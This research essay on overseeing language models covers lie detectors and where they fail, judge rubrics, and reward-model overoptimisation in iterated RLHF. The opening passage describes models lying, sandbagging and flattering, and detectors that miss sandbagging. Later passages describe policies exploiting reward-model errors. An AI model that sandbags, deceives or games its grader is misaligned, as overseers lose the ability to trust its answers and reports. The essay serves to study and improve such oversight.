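Detectors trained on a model's own lies are still less reliable on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned models, rather than training probes, to recognise them. For kinds of lie in the training data, the detectors ranked a lie above a truthful answer 95% of the time, up from 60% before fine-tuning. For other kinds, they did so 70% to 75% of the time.

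Detectors trained on other kinds of lie did worst on sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less able than it is, and almost never learned to spot it. Training on factual lies also did not help detectors spot lies told in role-play. Transfer worked better between settings that looked alike, such as two variants of sycophancy, or a model denying that it can draw and a model deliberately playing chess badly. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting rather than a general sign of deceit.

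Other results are more encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of unrelated chat, though they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a much larger model with no special training ranked lies correctly 98% to 99% of the time when simply asked. A broad judge may therefore handle unfamiliar behaviour better than a narrow detector fitted closely to one dataset.

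### Do rubrics make taste checkable?

A rubric replaces one question about overall quality with several narrower ones. For a reply to someone grieving, the criteria might be that it acknowledges the loss, offers one practical step and stays under 150 words. A program can count the words, so the length criterion has no judge error. A practical step is fairly easy to recognise, but judging whether the acknowledgement sounds sincere is almost as hard as judging the whole reply.

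Rubrics therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ when the narrow questions are easier than the broad one, but they do not change the density ratio. Errors also accumulate across criteria. A judge that errs independently on 2% of verdicts for each of eight criteria gets at least one verdict wrong on about 15% of answers. Best-of-$n$ selection can then favour the answers whose total scores are raised by those errors.

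A rubric keeps the standard fixed. Raters who have grown used to flattery can't change a written rule against empty praise, though they may apply it more leniently. But someone chose the criteria and their weights, and people who would have chosen differently still disagree with the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore counts rubrics, prompts and thresholds as parts of the reward function, and advises developers to record every version of them. It also recommends testing the policy with measures other than the reward model used to train it.

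Shen and colleagues let the user change how much each objective, such as accuracy or engagement, counts when the model writes an answer, rather than fixing these weights in advance. Their model has a separate output layer for each objective. People with different priorities can therefore get different answers from one model, but the method does not help when they disagree about what counts as engaging.

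They also found that using a step grader to choose among possible next steps gave the largest gains where rewards were checkable, while tasks with noisier, subjective rewards gained more from training on several objectives at once. This fits the density-ratio argument, since selection is limited by the grader's accuracy on the highest-scoring candidates. The fit is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways. On this evidence, rubrics make parts of a subjective task checkable, but the parts that remain uncheckable are often the ones people care about most.

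### Fresh labels from people

A model's own outputs still matter for oversight on subjective tasks such as writing stories or giving advice, even though external answers may be the better training pairs there. Labels on those outputs teach the judge about what the policy actually writes, whereas the training pairs teach the policy what it could write. On a checkable task, the checker can label every new answer with almost no effort, but on a subjective task only people can show whether the judge still agrees with them.

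Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the value of such labels over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a simulated rater labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. After a single round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but with repeated labelling the score stayed positive at the same distance.

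Some of the gain came from using newer answers. A reward model trained only on the newest answers had no more data than the first one, but the policy trained against it still did better. Keeping the labels from every round worked best, which agrees with Cieślak and Łubiński's finding that a grader needs old failures as well as new outputs. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The policy did best when each round started again from the original model, because a policy that had exploited a reward model was hard to repair.

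The experiment used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. More importantly, the simulated rater was a fixed reward model. The results therefore support fresh labels as a remedy for covariate shift, but the experiment did not test disagreement or changing tastes. In the flattery example, fresh labels raised the policy's flattery rate from 60% to 97%.

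The two remedies can conflict, because covariate shift is a reason to keep old labels, while a change of standard makes some of them wrong. A developer could tell which problem is present by asking current raters to re-judge a sample of old answers. The answers are the same, so any new disagreement beyond the raters' usual inconsistency must come from a change in the standard. If the raters still agree with the old labels but the judge does badly on new answers, the model's outputs have changed.

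To find out whether the model has changed how its raters judge replies, the developer could ask daily users and similar people who have never used the model to rate the same replies. A gap between the groups' ratings would show that fresh labels from regular users were no longer an independent check, though it would not show which group was right. This comparison would be best done early, while there are still people who have not used the model.
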